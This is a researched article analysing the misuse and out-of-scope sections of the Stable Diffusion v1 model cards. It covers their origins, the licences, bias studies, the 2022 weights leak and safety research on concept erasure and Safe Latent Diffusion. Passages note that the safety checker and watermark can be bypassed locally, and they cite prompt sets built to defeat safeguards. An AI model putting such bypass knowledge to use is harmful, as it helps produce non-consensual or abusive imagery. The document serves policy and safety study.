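# The Misuse and Out-of-Scope Use Sections of the Stable Diffusion v1 Model Cards

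## The DALL-E Mini card and the text taken from it, June to August 2022

Stable Diffusion v1 is a text-to-image model, which turns a written description into a picture. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* lists Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser as its developers. CompVis, the Machine Vision and Learning Group at LMU Munich, published the model in August 2022, and the company Stability AI had donated the computing power. The model works on compressed pictures. An autoencoder, a network that shrinks images and restores them, cuts height and width by a factor of eight. A second network learns to remove noise from the small version, guided by the text, and the autoencoder then expands the result to full size.

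Compression reduces the computing power the model needs. According to the project's README, copied on Ecosyste.ms, it requires a graphics card with at least 10 GB of memory, which many hobbyists already owned. This mattered because the August publication was an open-weights release, in which the developer puts a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, online for anyone to download, run and modify. After that, the developer cannot see what people type into their own copies or refuse their requests.

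CompVis described what the model was for in model cards, documents published alongside a model that state its intended uses, limits, training data and evaluation. Each of the four checkpoints (saved versions of the weights, numbered v1-1 to v1-4) has a card, and all four cards contain the same passage under the heading "Misuse, Malicious Use, and Out-of-Scope Use". Rombach and Esser wrote almost none of this passage. According to a note above it, the text comes from the model card of DALL-E Mini, an earlier and much weaker image generator, and "applies in the same way to Stable Diffusion v1".

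### What model cards were for

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues had proposed the format four years earlier, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), as a record of one or two pages to accompany every released model. They were mainly worried about uneven performance, such as face recognition that fails on darker-skinned women, and most of their template concerns measurement. A short section on intended use includes a prompt for out-of-scope uses, which they modelled on the warning labels on food and toys. Their sample entries are dry: one reads "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens", and another directs people with colour photographs to a different classifier.

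An out-of-scope use in this sense is one the model was not built for and is not fit for, whatever the user intends. The 2018 template has no separate heading for malicious use. The closest it comes is a prompt under "Ethical Considerations" for developers to try to identify who might be harmed, how likely the harm is and how severe, and to record whatever they could not determine. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's quality depends on the integrity of the people who write it, and they doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones. They also wanted outside audits and adversarial testing.

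### How the DALL-E Mini card came about

DALL-E Mini was a volunteer project, led by Boris Dayma, to reproduce OpenAI's image generator DALL-E on a smaller scale. According to Weights & Biases' *DALL-E Mini Explained*, it began in a community week run by Google Cloud and Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models. The team trained the model on about 15 million images, and it was roughly 27 times smaller than the original. According to Popular Science's *The Dall-E Mini image generator's ridiculousness might be its main appeal*, people mostly laughed at the pictures, but the risk of misuse would grow as such tools improved.

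Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that a model card on the site is the README file in the model's folder. Anyone may propose a change to it. The first couple of dozen proposals listed for DALL-E Mini have little to do with documentation. Number 15 is titled "Mickey mouse kicks a baby", and some visitors had apparently mistaken the proposal form for the prompt box.

The first real card was number 24, meg's *Creating initial model card*. The account has a staff badge and most likely belongs to Margaret Mitchell, lead author of the 2018 paper, who was by then at Hugging Face. The card was a stopgap made up of three introductory sentences followed by OpenAI's own card for DALL-E. The out-of-scope uses in OpenAI's card are purely technical. OpenAI called the model inappropriate for high-fidelity image processing and advised against using it as a general-purpose image compressor. These warnings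 were a poor fit for DALL-E Mini, because OpenAI had written them about DALL-E's image compressor and DALL-E Mini used a different one. A later proposal, puffy310's *Update README.md*, shows the pasted card as the existing text to be replaced, so the card did go live.

puffy310, a contributor from outside the company, had drafted the first card that addressed behaviour. The *DALL-E Mega Model Card* (DALL-E Mega was the largest version of DALL-E Mini) recommends against deliberately harmful prompts except for research or other academic purposes. A footnote adds, "Even without enforced restrictions it's just common sense". In the Hugging Face discussion thread, staff replied that they were already building a more detailed card and asked to fold this one into it, and puffy310 agreed.

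The detailed card arrived with proposal number 30, *Update Model Card*, which Marissa Gerchick, then on the Hugging Face staff, posted as "Marissa" and Dayma merged. Proposals are numbered in the order in which people open them, and number 29, doryishunky's *Update README.md* (2022), dates from 10 June 2022, so number 30 was opened on or after that day. The new title and opening paragraph were already in place by number 34, Ezi's *model card updates and hopefully it also deactivates the inference widget*, and the proposals in between were a stray prompt and two edits to the metadata. The misuse text therefore most likely entered with Gerchick's version, on or soon after 10 June, although a reviewer in the thread promised minor updates after the merge, and one of those could have changed the wording.

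Ten people signed the finished card: Dayma, Mitchell, Ezi Ozoani, Gerchick, Irene Solaiman, Clémentine Fourrier, Sasha Luccioni, Emily Witko, Nazneen Rajani and Julian Herrera. Only Dayma had also developed the model.

Six of the ten had just helped write the card for BLOOM, a large open language model from the research collaboration BigScience. BigScience's *Update Model Card* (2022) contains version 1.0 of that card, dated 23 May. The layout is recognisably the same, with "Direct Use" and "Downstream Use" (use after further training, or inside a larger product) followed by a heading for misuse and out-of-scope use, with a subsection for each. The BLOOM card also has the same phrase, "is a misuse of this model. This includes", followed by eight bullet points. Malicious use, which the 2018 template had left to the ethics section, now shared a heading with uses for which the model was technically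 unfit.

The DALL-E Mini card differs from the BLOOM card more in content than in form. The BLOOM card defines misuse as intentional harm, the violation of rights or other malicious activity, while the DALL-E Mini card refers more narrowly to "content that is cruel to individuals". It omits surveillance without consent, as well as the warnings about medicine, law, finance and scoring job applicants, which make little sense for an image generator. It also lacks the BLOOM card's legal backing. BigScience referred readers to a licence with binding restrictions on use, which were informed by the card's prohibited uses, according to an account published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. DALL-E Mini was released under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that permits use for any purpose.

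Hugging Face staff were soon reusing the sentences as stock text. On 12 July 2022 Marissa's *Update model card* (2022) proposed a new card for a small language model that fills in missing words. The proposed text, in Hugging Face's *Update model card*, repeats the warning about "hostile or alienating environments" and the statement that the model was not trained to give "true representations of people or events". The second statement is an odd fit for a model whose main job is to predict missing words. Later that year Ozoani, Gerchick and Mitchell published Hugging Face's *Model Card Guidebook* with a general template. The current version, Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template*, no longer gives misuse a separate heading and covers it under "Out-of-Scope Use".

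### What Rombach and Esser kept and changed

The Stable Diffusion card first appears in Rombach's commit *stable diffusion*, preserved in a copy on an Imperial College London server. The copy is undated, but the card cites a paper on image sampling that went online in July 2022 and lists the licence as "Proprietary", so it was written between that paper's appearance and the open licence of 22 August. The misuse text already has its final wording in this version, and the card ends with the statement that it "is based on the DALL-E Mini model card".

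The wording below comes from a Hugging Face copy of the earlier card, the *DALL·E Mini Model Card*. A second Hugging Face copy agrees with it on direct use.

| Passage | DALL-E Mini card (copy) | Stable Diffusion v1 cards |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "research and personal consumption" | "research purposes only" |
| Direct uses | Supporting creativity, humorous content, curiosity about the model | Five "research areas and tasks" |
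| Downstream uses | Research on limits and biases, educational or creative tools, artwork and design, anything users discover | No such heading; the first three become research areas |
| General rule against hostile or alienating images | Present | Same words |
| Out-of-scope use | Factual content about people or events | Same words |
| Lead-in to the list of misuses | "This includes" | "This includes, but is not limited to" |
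| List of misuses | Eight items | Same eight, same order |
| People | Faces "are not generated properly" | Faces "may not be generated properly" |
| Realism | Animals "usually unrealistic" | "does not achieve perfect photorealism" |
| Advice on filtering | Filter out problematic content, for example with automated detectors | Absent |
| Writers | Ten, one of them a developer of the model | Two, both developers of the model |

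The eight items are demeaning or dehumanising representations, the promotion of discriminatory content or stereotypes, impersonation without consent, sexual content without the consent of those who might see it, mis- and disinformation, egregious violence and gore, and two kinds of copyright breach (sharing protected material, and sharing altered versions of it). Rombach and Esser added "but is not limited to" to the sentence that introduces the list, which rules out the argument that a cruel use is permitted because it is unlisted. The gain is small, since "includes" never implied a complete list. The addition also restores a qualification lost as the text passed from BLOOM, whose writers had called their list non-exhaustive.

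The Stable Diffusion v1 cards make larger changes to the permitted uses. The DALL-E Mini card's list includes fan art, visual puns and fairy-tale illustrations, and ends by inviting readers to find applications of their own. The Stable Diffusion cards drop all of this. They keep artwork, design and educational or creative tools almost word for word, but list them as kinds of research. They also add two entries, the safe deployment of models that can generate harmful content and research on generative models. The restriction to research is stricter on its face than anything in the DALL-E Mini card, but the activities it covers are largely the same.

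The most surprising omission from the CompVis card is the DALL-E Mini card's advice to filter out problematic content with "automated models that detect violence or pornography". CompVis left out the whole short list of recommendations that included it. Its limitations section adds a warning that the training data contains adult material and that the model is "not fit for product use without additional safety mechanisms and considerations", but does not specify which mechanisms. CompVis also dropped a content warning and several findings from early tests of DALL-E Mini, for instance that it tended to produce people who looked white and sometimes showed them in positions of privilege over people of colour. It kept a general paragraph on Western defaults.

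### Whether the text "applies in the same way"

The misuse text, as a set of rules, applies to Stable Diffusion as well as to DALL-E Mini. If impersonating someone without consent is wrong, it is wrong however good the image generator is. The out-of-scope clause also holds for both models as a statement about training, since neither was trained to check its images against the facts.

The misuse text taken from the DALL-E Mini card describes Stable Diffusion's risks poorly, and the best evidence is in the limitations sections that the developers themselves wrote or revised. DALL-E Mini could not draw faces properly. Anyone who tried to use it to impersonate a neighbour or fake a news photograph would mostly have produced a smear, so the technical limit prevented much of what the rule prohibited. Rombach and Esser softened "are not generated properly" to "may not be generated properly", and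 they replaced a line about unrealistic animals with one saying that photorealism was not perfect. The finished v1-1 card opens by describing a model "capable of generating photo-realistic images given any text input". They had updated the description of the model's abilities but not the list of its possible misuses.

The two models also differed greatly in scale. According to Hugging Face's copy of the card, DALL-E Mini was trained for 72 hours on a single device with eight processor cores. The larger DALL-E Mega, which the same app used, had been training for 40 to 45 days on a much bigger machine. For Stable Diffusion v1, CompVis reports 150,000 hours on high-end graphics processors and a dataset of billions of images. These figures don't measure harm, but they make it hard to assume that the two models carried similar risks.

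The change shows in an early version of the v1-4 card, where the prompt in the sample code was "19th Century wooden engraving of Elon musk". patrickvonplaten later removed it in *Update README.md* along with other duplicated instructions, apparently to tidy the card. An engraving would not fool anyone, but whoever wrote the sample expected the model to produce a recognisable living person on request, even though the same card had a rule on impersonation.

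Rombach and Esser acknowledged that they had borrowed the text and linked to the source, which was written by people who knew the subject better than most. Hugging Face's template now recommends that someone skilled in analysing technology and society help with the out-of-scope section. Two developers may not have been able to fill that role, and any rules they wrote from scratch might well have been worse.

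The Stable Diffusion card reports no test to support the word "same". The 2018 paper recommended that a card state the likelihood and magnitude of harms, or admit that they were unknown, and this card does neither. Its evaluation section compares the checkpoints on 10,000 captions from a standard image dataset, but doesn't measure how readily the model would produce a real person's face, a sexual image or a plausible fake event. The current template has an optional section for such results, which includes a question about non-consensual intimate imagery.

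## What the Stable Diffusion v1 cards allow, exclude and leave out

The text on use in the Stable Diffusion v1 cards runs to fewer than 300 words. It opens with "Direct Use", where CompVis described the model as "intended for research purposes only" and listed five possible research areas and tasks:

- deploying models safely when they could produce harmful content
- finding out where generative models fall short and how they are biased
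- making artworks, and other uses in design and the arts
- building tools for teaching or creative work
- studying generative models in general

The list of research "areas and tasks" covers studying a model's biases, but its wording also fits making an album cover or building a drawing app for schools, neither of which is research. A strict reader could take the entries to mean research into how artists and teachers might use such a model, though CompVis included "tasks" as well as "areas", and generating an artwork is a task rather than a field of study. On the looser reading, almost anyone with a harmless purpose qualifies, and the restriction excludes little except commercial use, which the licence of 22 August 2022 permits anyway.

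CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-4 Model Card* has one more statement about intended use, far below the list of misuses. Under "Safety Module", CompVis wrote that the model is intended to be used with the safety checker, an image classifier shipped with the software to reduce explicit outputs. The v1-1 card and CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card* have no such section.

### The general rule and the out-of-scope clause

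The misuse text begins with a two-sentence general rule. The first sentence covers people who "intentionally" make or spread images that produce "hostile or alienating environments". This is a loose test of intent, since "intentionally" could apply to making the image or to the hostility it causes. The second sentence extends the rule to images that people would "foreseeably find disturbing, distressing, or offensive". This test depends on whether a sensible person would have foreseen the offence, regardless of the user's purpose. The same sentence also covers content that "propagates historical or current stereotypes", which on its face requires neither intent nor foresight.

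The tests can conflict. Someone who posts a crude picture about a neighbour's religion but means no harm passes the test of intent and fails the test of foreseeable offence. An illustrator who paints a frightening cover for a horror novel can foresee that it will disturb people, but does not create a hostile environment for anyone. Read literally, the second sentence applies to the illustration too, though common sense and the permission to generate artworks would exempt it. CompVis did not rank the tests or explain whose reaction counts.

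The "Out-of-Scope Use" clause describes what the model cannot do and forbids nothing. CompVis did not train the model to give factual or true representations of people or events, so using it for that purpose is "out-of-scope for the abilities of this model". A teacher who asks for a picture of the signing of a treaty does nothing wrong, but the model will produce a plausible scene in which the faces, the room and the number of signatories are all invented.

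False images of events fall under both the out-of-scope clause and the misuse list. Suppose someone generates a photograph of a made-up explosion at a government building. Using the model to record an event is out of scope because it has no means of checking what happened. If that person circulates the image as news, it is also "mis- and disinformation", one of the eight listed misuses. The warning about the model's abilities may help people who would otherwise trust the picture, but it does not stop the person who made it, who needs only a convincing image.

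An image can be both an out-of-scope use and a misuse even when the user acts in good faith. Misinformation usually means false information passed on by mistake, so the teacher who prints the invented treaty scene in a handout as a genuine picture has arguably done both.

### The eight misuses

The list of misuses follows a sentence about content that is "cruel to individuals", but only some of its items fit that description. For example, a false story about an election may not name anyone, and breaching a stock-photo licence is not cruel.

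The broadest item covers demeaning, dehumanising "or otherwise harmful" representations of people or their environments, cultures and religions, and its list ends with "etc." It does not mention intent, so a picture can qualify regardless of what the user intended. It also has no exception for satire, so a cartoonist who mocks a church would have to argue that mockery is not demeaning.

The cards list "intentionally promoting or propagating" discriminatory content or harmful stereotypes as a misuse, so this item requires intent. Suppose a user asks for a picture of a chief executive, gets a white man and puts the image on a company website. That may spread a stereotype under the general rule, but it does not fall under this item if the user didn't intend to spread one.

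Impersonating people without their consent is the only item that depends on the consent of the person in the picture. It clearly covers a fake profile photograph. It may not cover an image that nobody would take for real, or one that its maker labels as generated, because impersonating someone ordinarily means passing as them.

The item on sexual content also depends on consent, but that of "the people who might see it". This protects people from unwanted pornography but doesn't require the consent of the person depicted. If a man generates a nude picture of a colleague and looks at it alone, or sends it to friends who asked for it, everyone who sees it has consented.

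Only two of the eight items could apply to the colleague's case. Impersonation fits if the picture passes for a real photograph, but less well if the man tells his friends how he made it. Demeaning content fits better, since most people would find it degrading to be the subject of such an image. The opening words about cruelty and the general rule also support excluding this use, because the colleague would foreseeably be distressed to find out. One more line would have excluded it explicitly. Without that line, a fair reader would still conclude that the cards exclude it, but only after several steps of inference, even though it is one of the most obvious abuses of a model that can draw people.

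The cards do not mention children. The item on sexual content covers a sexual image of a child only if someone might see it unwillingly, which is the wrong test. The item on demeaning or harmful representations would cover it, and many countries prohibit such images regardless of what a model card contains. Attachment A, the licence's list of forbidden uses, also covers harm to minors. But CompVis itself warns of adult material in the training data, so the cards' omission of children is hard to defend.

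The next entry is only the phrase "Mis- and disinformation", with no definition and no threshold of harm. The entry on violence and gore sets its threshold with the single word "egregious" and makes no exception for medical illustration, war painting or horror films. Unlike the entry on sexual content, it doesn't take the viewers' consent into account, so a picture of a massacre is a misuse even if the people viewing it asked to see it.

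The last two items cover sharing copyrighted or licensed material, and sharing altered versions of it, in violation of its terms of use. Both apply only to sharing, so generating a picture of Mickey Mouse and keeping it on one's own computer breaches neither. The list does not mention imitating a living painter's style. It also does not cover CompVis' own use of other people's pictures for training, because it deals only with what users do.

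A user could also breach the copyright items by accident. CompVis reported "some degree of memorization" of images that appear more than once in the training data, so the model can reproduce a picture the user has never seen. Rombach's research-stage card lacks this warning, which Esser (2022) added for the public release in *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License*.

### Harm that the user did not intend

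The words "malicious" and "intentionally" suggest a user who sets out to do harm. Within about three months of the release, researchers were testing to what extent harm depended on the user's intent.

For *Safe Latent Diffusion*, posted in November 2022 and published in 2023, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues assembled 4,703 prompts written by real users. They used 26 keywords and phrases to describe seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. For each keyword or phrase, they collected up to 250 prompts from Lexica, an online collection of Stable Diffusion images. They then generated ten images per prompt with v1-4, without safety measures, and ran two automatic classifiers on the images.

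The classifiers flagged 39% of the images as inappropriate, with rates ranging from 34% for harassment and illegal activity to 52% for shocking images. But a standard tool for detecting abusive language rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, so a filter for bad words would have stopped very few of them. A prompt's toxicity was only weakly correlated with how inappropriate its images were (rank correlation 0.22).

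Lexica matches search terms to pictures, so the prompts behind the 39% had probably produced disturbing images already, and the figure is not a rate for ordinary use. One of the classifiers also flags too many images. Schramowski and colleagues estimate its false alarm rate at roughly 9%, the share still flagged after their strongest countermeasure, which would lower the true figure to about a third. A politely worded prompt can also come from someone who wanted gore.

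A smaller experiment in the same paper is better evidence about intent. The researchers used prompts such as "japanese body" and "nigerian body" for 50 countries and generated 100 images for each. On average, 35% of the images showed explicit nudity, but for Japan the figure was over 75%. The training data was skewed in the same way. Of the 100 training images closest to "japanese body", 90% were explicit, compared with an average of 22% across the 50 countries. The researchers chose the prompt because it is ambiguous, but a student looking for an anatomical drawing could easily have typed it.

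Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, asked v1-4 for "a photo of the face of" someone with a given trait or job, and generated 100 images for each prompt. "A terrorist" produced brown faces with dark beards. They also compared the results for ten occupations with US labour statistics. In the generated images, 99% of software developers were classified as white, compared with 56% of the real workforce. All of the generated flight attendants were classified as women, although women are only a slight majority in that job. Prompts that contradicted a stereotype often failed to override it, and "a white poor person" still produced mostly darker skin.

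Those percentages come from CLIP, the network whose text encoder Stable Diffusion uses to interpret prompts. Bianchi and colleagues used it to compare each generated face with averages from a set of real photographs. CLIP has biases too, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain, but the sample pictures in the paper still show the pattern. None of these prompts falls under the listed misuse of stereotypes, because the user did not intend to produce them.

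Both studies describe a model from 2022, and later versions have not solved the problem. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, used gender-neutral prompts to generate 8,000 images of people in 20 occupations with four later versions. Men made up 77.0% of the people in the images from version 1.5, 81.0% from the later SDXL and 70.1% from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Half of the occupations were historically associated with women, such as nursing and library work, yet 57.6% of the images for those occupations showed men. Gupta and Brown used software to label every image, including any in which it could not find a face, and checked only 50 labels by hand, so some of the skew may come from the software.

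The direction of the bias varies by model. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) tested six newer image generators on hospital jobs. Every model drew nurses only as women and surgeons mostly as men, but FLUX.1-dev showed women in most of the other roles. The same prompt produces different stereotypes in different models, so it is difficult to attribute the difference to the user.

Racial bias that the user did not request also appears in images generated from harmful prompts. Schneider and Hagendorff (2024), in *When Image Generation Goes Wrong*, gave deliberately harmful prompts to ten popular Stable Diffusion models, including v1-4, and saw no refusals. The prompts did not mention race. Black people made up about 12% of the people in the images overall, but about a quarter of those in scenes of gang violence.

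Intent still matters a good deal, since people who want harmful pictures can usually get them. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), researchers rewrote news captions as unsafe prompts for five open models, and human raters found harmful content in 89.2% of the images from gore prompts and 47.6% of those from sexual prompts. The misuse text is a reasonable set of rules for people who seek out such pictures, but it doesn't deal with the student or web designer who gets one without asking.

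The cards do warn of such bias, in a section separate from the misuse text. It acknowledges that image models can "reinforce or exacerbate social biases" and that white and Western cultures are often the default. CompVis had also listed the study of biases among its research areas, so these researchers were doing what it had asked. This is a good answer to any charge that CompVis concealed the problem, but the bias section offers little guidance. It attributes the problem to a shortage of images with non-English captions, which doesn't obviously explain the all-female flight attendants or the nudity associated with one nationality, and it gives no advice on what to do about a biased result.

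### The safety research that CompVis invited

Safe deployment came first on CompVis' list of research areas, and Schramowski and colleagues cited that encouragement in nearly the same words. Their countermeasure, also called Safe Latent Diffusion, changes how the model removes noise. At each step v1-4 normally makes two estimates of the noise, one without the prompt and one with it, and exaggerates the difference so that the picture follows the prompt. The researchers added a third estimate, based on a list of unwanted things such as "hate", "nudity" and "child abuse". The calculation becomes:

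guided estimate = plain estimate + s × (prompt estimate − plain estimate − safety term)

Here s sets how closely the picture follows the prompt. The safety term points towards the unwanted content, so subtracting it steers the picture away. The term applies only where the prompt is leading towards that content. In the milder settings it starts only after the first few steps, which preserves the composition. The strongest setting cut flagged images from 39% to 9% with no further training. The method depends on the model having learned what the unwanted content looks like, and the researchers noted that someone could reverse the direction to produce more of it.

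Much of the later work is on concept erasure, which means altering a model so that it can no longer draw a particular thing. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) describes v1-4 as the most widely used base model in earlier erasure studies. Researchers were still using it regularly late in 2026. In July, *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) reported experiments, all on v1-4, that removed celebrities, art styles and cartoon characters such as Snoopy. In October, *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) used v1-4 for its main experiments, with sets of 100 concepts to erase and 100 to keep. The celebrities correspond roughly to the misuse item on impersonation, and the characters to those on copyright.

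The 4,703 prompts also remain in use. *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) used them on v1-4, along with three sets of prompts designed to defeat safeguards. *Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026) applied the seven categories to newer models that build a picture piece by piece instead of removing noise.

Later work uses Safe Latent Diffusion as a baseline, and it does not always do well. In November 2026, *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* compared methods on selected parts of the prompt set, using a success score on which higher is better. Unmodified v1-4 averaged 35.0, Safe Latent Diffusion at its strongest 39.5 and the new method 73.6. Safe Latent Diffusion scored 86.7 on sexual content but only 5.0 on self-harm, where the unmodified model scored 43.3. These scores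 are not comparable with the 2022 percentages, since the prompts and the measure differ, but they make the original improvement look less general than it first seemed.

Researchers probably keep returning to v1-4 because it is small and open, and because they can compare their results with earlier ones. But a fix for a model from 2022 may not work on current ones, which is why *Double Projections* also tests its method on FLUX.

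## From access on request to an open licence, August 2022

Researchers could get the weights of Stable Diffusion v1 up to twelve days before the public release. According to the trade site ActuIA, Stability AI announced on 10 August 2022 that it would make the model available to about 1,000 researchers. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* said that Hugging Face would host the weights for people given access. In its README, CompVis offered the checkpoints only on request and only for academic research, "to prevent misuse and harm", and promised a public release under a more permissive licence. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) noted on 18 August that the model, unlike OpenAI's DALL-E 2, had no filter against images of public figures.

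Far more people were using the model without having the weights. Stability AI counted over 10,000 beta testers, who made 1.7 million images a day through the chat service Discord. A company that hosts a model can close a user's account, but to limit how researchers used copies on their own machines, CompVis relied on a licence and on choosing who received the weights.

### The research licence and the leak

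Esser's public-release commit replaced a four-sentence licence, and the old text is preserved in the commit. The old licence reserved all rights, limited the weights to research and forbade passing them on without the authors' consent. It also forbade distributing "harmful, offensive, dehumanizing content" made with the weights, or other generated content described in the card's "Misuse and Malicious Use" section.

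That reference gave the list of eight misuses legal force, because a licence sets the conditions for using the model, while a model card on its own only describes what the developers want. The reference covered only one section of the card, so the general rule about hostile images and the out-of-scope clause remained advice.

The clause restricted distributing the listed images but not generating them, so someone who made one and kept it did not breach the clause. The limit to research use would have ruled out most private misuse anyway. The clause also had no exception for research, so read literally, it stopped a researcher from printing a harmful sample in a paper, even though CompVis had invited research on safe deployment. It seems unlikely that CompVis would have objected to such a paper.

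The weights leaked before the public release. The AI Incident Database entry *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn* dates the incident to 17 August 2022. It describes the model as "reportedly leaked on 4chan", an anonymous forum whose users then made pornographic images of celebrities. The entry relies on a single TechCrunch report, and its date could refer to either the leak or the images. ActuIA also reports a leak before the release but gives no date.

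*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a survey of how developers publish their models, dates the leak to 12 days after Stability AI first offered a hosted version. Counting from 10 August would put the leak on 22 August, the day of the public release, so either the count starts from an earlier service or one of the dates is wrong. There is reasonably good evidence that the leak happened, but 17 August is only the best available estimate of its date.

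Any researcher who posted the weights broke the licence. The people who downloaded them from a forum had not asked CompVis for access or agreed to its terms. If the date of 17 August is right, the screening of users worked for about a week.

### The open licence and the card

On 22 August CompVis put the weights on Hugging Face under the CreativeML Open RAIL-M licence. RAIL stands for "Responsible AI License", which lets people use and modify a model but forbids certain uses. CompVis based its version on the licence for BLOOM, the language model whose card had also influenced the DALL-E Mini card.

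The new licence is only "informed by the model card". It does not require users to follow the card and has its own list of forbidden uses, Attachment A. The eight misuses therefore lost the legal force the research licence had given them. The card does seem to be part of what users receive under the new licence, since the definition of "Complementary Material" includes accompanying documentation.

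The model card and the licence had diverged on commercial use. The licence allowed companies to sell products built on the model, and Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* described it as permissive and open to commercial users. Esser revised the card's sections on limitations and bias in the same commit, but left in the statement that the model was "intended for research purposes only".

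The licence prevails over the card because it "governs the use of the model", while the card describes what the developers intended. To reconcile the two, the README confirmed that the licence permits commercial use, repeated the card's warning about products, and called the weights "research artifacts". The position is coherent, but someone who read only the card would have misunderstood what they were allowed to do.

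### The eight misuses and Attachment A

Attachment A has eleven items, all of which appear in this table.

| Misuse in the card | Closest item in Attachment A | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Demeaning or dehumanising representations | Defaming, disparaging or harassing others | No mention of cultures or religions |
| Discriminatory content or stereotypes, if intentional | Discrimination based on legally protected characteristics; discrimination or harm based on social behaviour or personality | Covers effects as well as intent, but a stereotype alone may not be enough |
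| Impersonation without consent | None | Items on falsehood, personal information and defamation may apply |
| Sexual content without the viewers' consent | None for adults | The item on minors covers children |
| Mis- and disinformation | "Verifiably false" information meant to harm others | Requires a provable falsehood and a harmful purpose |
| Egregious violence and gore | None | Lawful gore is allowed |
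| Sharing copyrighted material against its terms | Breaking any applicable law | Depends on the law, not on the material's terms of use |
| Sharing altered copyrighted material against its terms | Breaking any applicable law | Same |
| No entry | Exploiting or harming minors | New |
| No entry | Personal information that can be used to harm someone | New |
| No entry | Exploiting a group's vulnerabilities to influence people harmfully | New |
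| No entry | Fully automated decisions that affect legal rights | New |
| No entry | Medical advice and the interpretation of medical results | New |
| No entry | Information for use in justice, policing, immigration or asylum | New |

The licence's ban on harming minors fills the worst gap in the card. Some of the other additions look odd in a licence for an image generator. The item on justice, for instance, gives "text profiling" as an example of how to predict crime, which makes more sense for a language model such as BLOOM. The licence also brought back restrictions similar to the BLOOM card's warnings about medicine and law, which the DALL-E Mini card had dropped.

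The licence's omissions are harder to judge. It covers asylum decisions but not gore or pornography, which might seem more relevant to an image generator. But it also had to suit horror illustrators and artists who draw nudes, and its preamble says it forbids only "very specific scenarios". A court could apply "verifiably false" more easily than the card's "mis- and disinformation", but the narrower wording doesn't cover a misleading picture that someone shares in good faith, or one that is too vague to disprove.

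The licence is stricter than the card on discrimination, because it covers any use that "has the effect of" discriminating. An employer who illustrated a job advertisement with stereotyped pictures might breach the licence without meaning to, if the pictures put some applicants at a disadvantage.

### How the restrictions were supposed to work

Under paragraphs 4 and 5 of the licence, anyone who passes the model on must give recipients a copy of the licence, include the restrictions in their own terms as an "enforceable provision" and require their users to comply. The same duties apply to anyone who offers the model as an online service, and to fine-tuned derivatives, which are made by training existing weights further, for example on pictures of one person. The maker of a derivative may choose other licence terms but must keep these restrictions. The method resembles copyleft, under which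 programmers who modify free software must share the result on the same terms, but here only the restrictions have to carry over, and the method fails if anyone in the chain leaves them out.

Paragraph 6 makes users accountable for the images they generate and for what happens to those images afterwards. The developers claim no rights in the images. The paragraph doesn't help anyone find the user who generated a particular image.

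In paragraph 7 of the licence, the developers reserve the right to restrict use that breaks its terms, "remotely or otherwise", and to update the model electronically. Users must make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. These powers suit a hosted service such as DALL-E 2, where OpenAI filtered prompts and pictures, suspended suspicious users and kept updating the system (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, *Video Deepfake Abuse*, 2025). CompVis had no equivalent control over a copy on someone's home computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers of open-weights models cannot guarantee that users will install updates, and that nobody can recall every copy. Websites can still remove a model, which the report considers a significant barrier to many casual abusers.

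Paragraph 2 of the licence is also somewhat hard to reconcile with the power to restrict use. It makes the copyright permission "perpetual" and "irrevocable", subject to the licence's terms, and no clause expressly ends that permission when a user breaks the rules. The patent permission ends only if the user brings a patent lawsuit over the model.

One of the software's two safeguards, the safety checker, examines each finished image. If it detects explicit content, CompVis' script replaces the image with a stored picture called "rick.jpeg", presumably a joke about the singer Rick Astley. Stability AI described the checker as a way to remove results "that may not be desired by the model user", and said its settings "can be readily adjusted". Like the card's item on sexual content, this purpose protects the viewer rather than the person in the picture.

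The other safeguard is an invisible watermark, the text "StableDiffusionV1", which the script adds to each image. CompVis supplied a small program to read it, so that viewers could recognise the image as machine-generated. The text is the same for every user, so it cannot show who made a picture. Anyone who runs the software on their own machine can do so without the safety checker or the watermark.

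### One image under each set of rules

Suppose a user makes a sexual image of a named woman without her consent and posts it on a public forum.

The card excludes the image mainly as demeaning content, as it does a nude picture of a colleague. Because the user posted the image publicly, the item on sexual content may also apply if some of the forum's readers did not want to see it.

The answer is clearest under the research licence. By posting the image, the user distributed a harmful representation of a person, which breached the licence whether or not the forum's readers consented. Making the image and keeping it would not have breached the clause on distribution, but it would hardly have counted as research. CompVis would also have had a record of the user's request for access, unless the user had the leaked copy.

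The answer is harder to reach under CreativeML Open RAIL-M because no item mentions sexual images of adults. The ban on defaming, disparaging or harassing others fits best. If the user presents the picture as real to hurt her, the item on harmful falsehoods applies too, and her name and recognisable face may count as personal information that can be used to harm her. The duty to obey the law is relevant only where the law already forbids such images. A court would probably find a breach, but the licence gives the woman no right to sue under it, so she would have to rely on the developers or on other law.

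If the safety checker is running and recognises the image as explicit, the user gets the replacement picture. The checker detects nudity but not whether the person consented, so it would also replace a nude self-portrait and could let through a degrading picture in which she is clothed. If the watermark survives, it may help her show that the image is fake, but it won't identify the person who posted it.

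### Whether anyone can enforce such a licence

*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* proposed these licences in 2020, before Stable Diffusion existed, as a way to turn ethical guidelines into binding terms and make responsible use "legally enforceable". Developers and data suppliers would decide how others could reuse their work. The paper presents licences as a way to spread norms and as a complement to legislation, which can take years to cover a new kind of harm. A licence could therefore do some good even if nobody sued, because a company with a legal department will usually avoid a use that its licence forbids.

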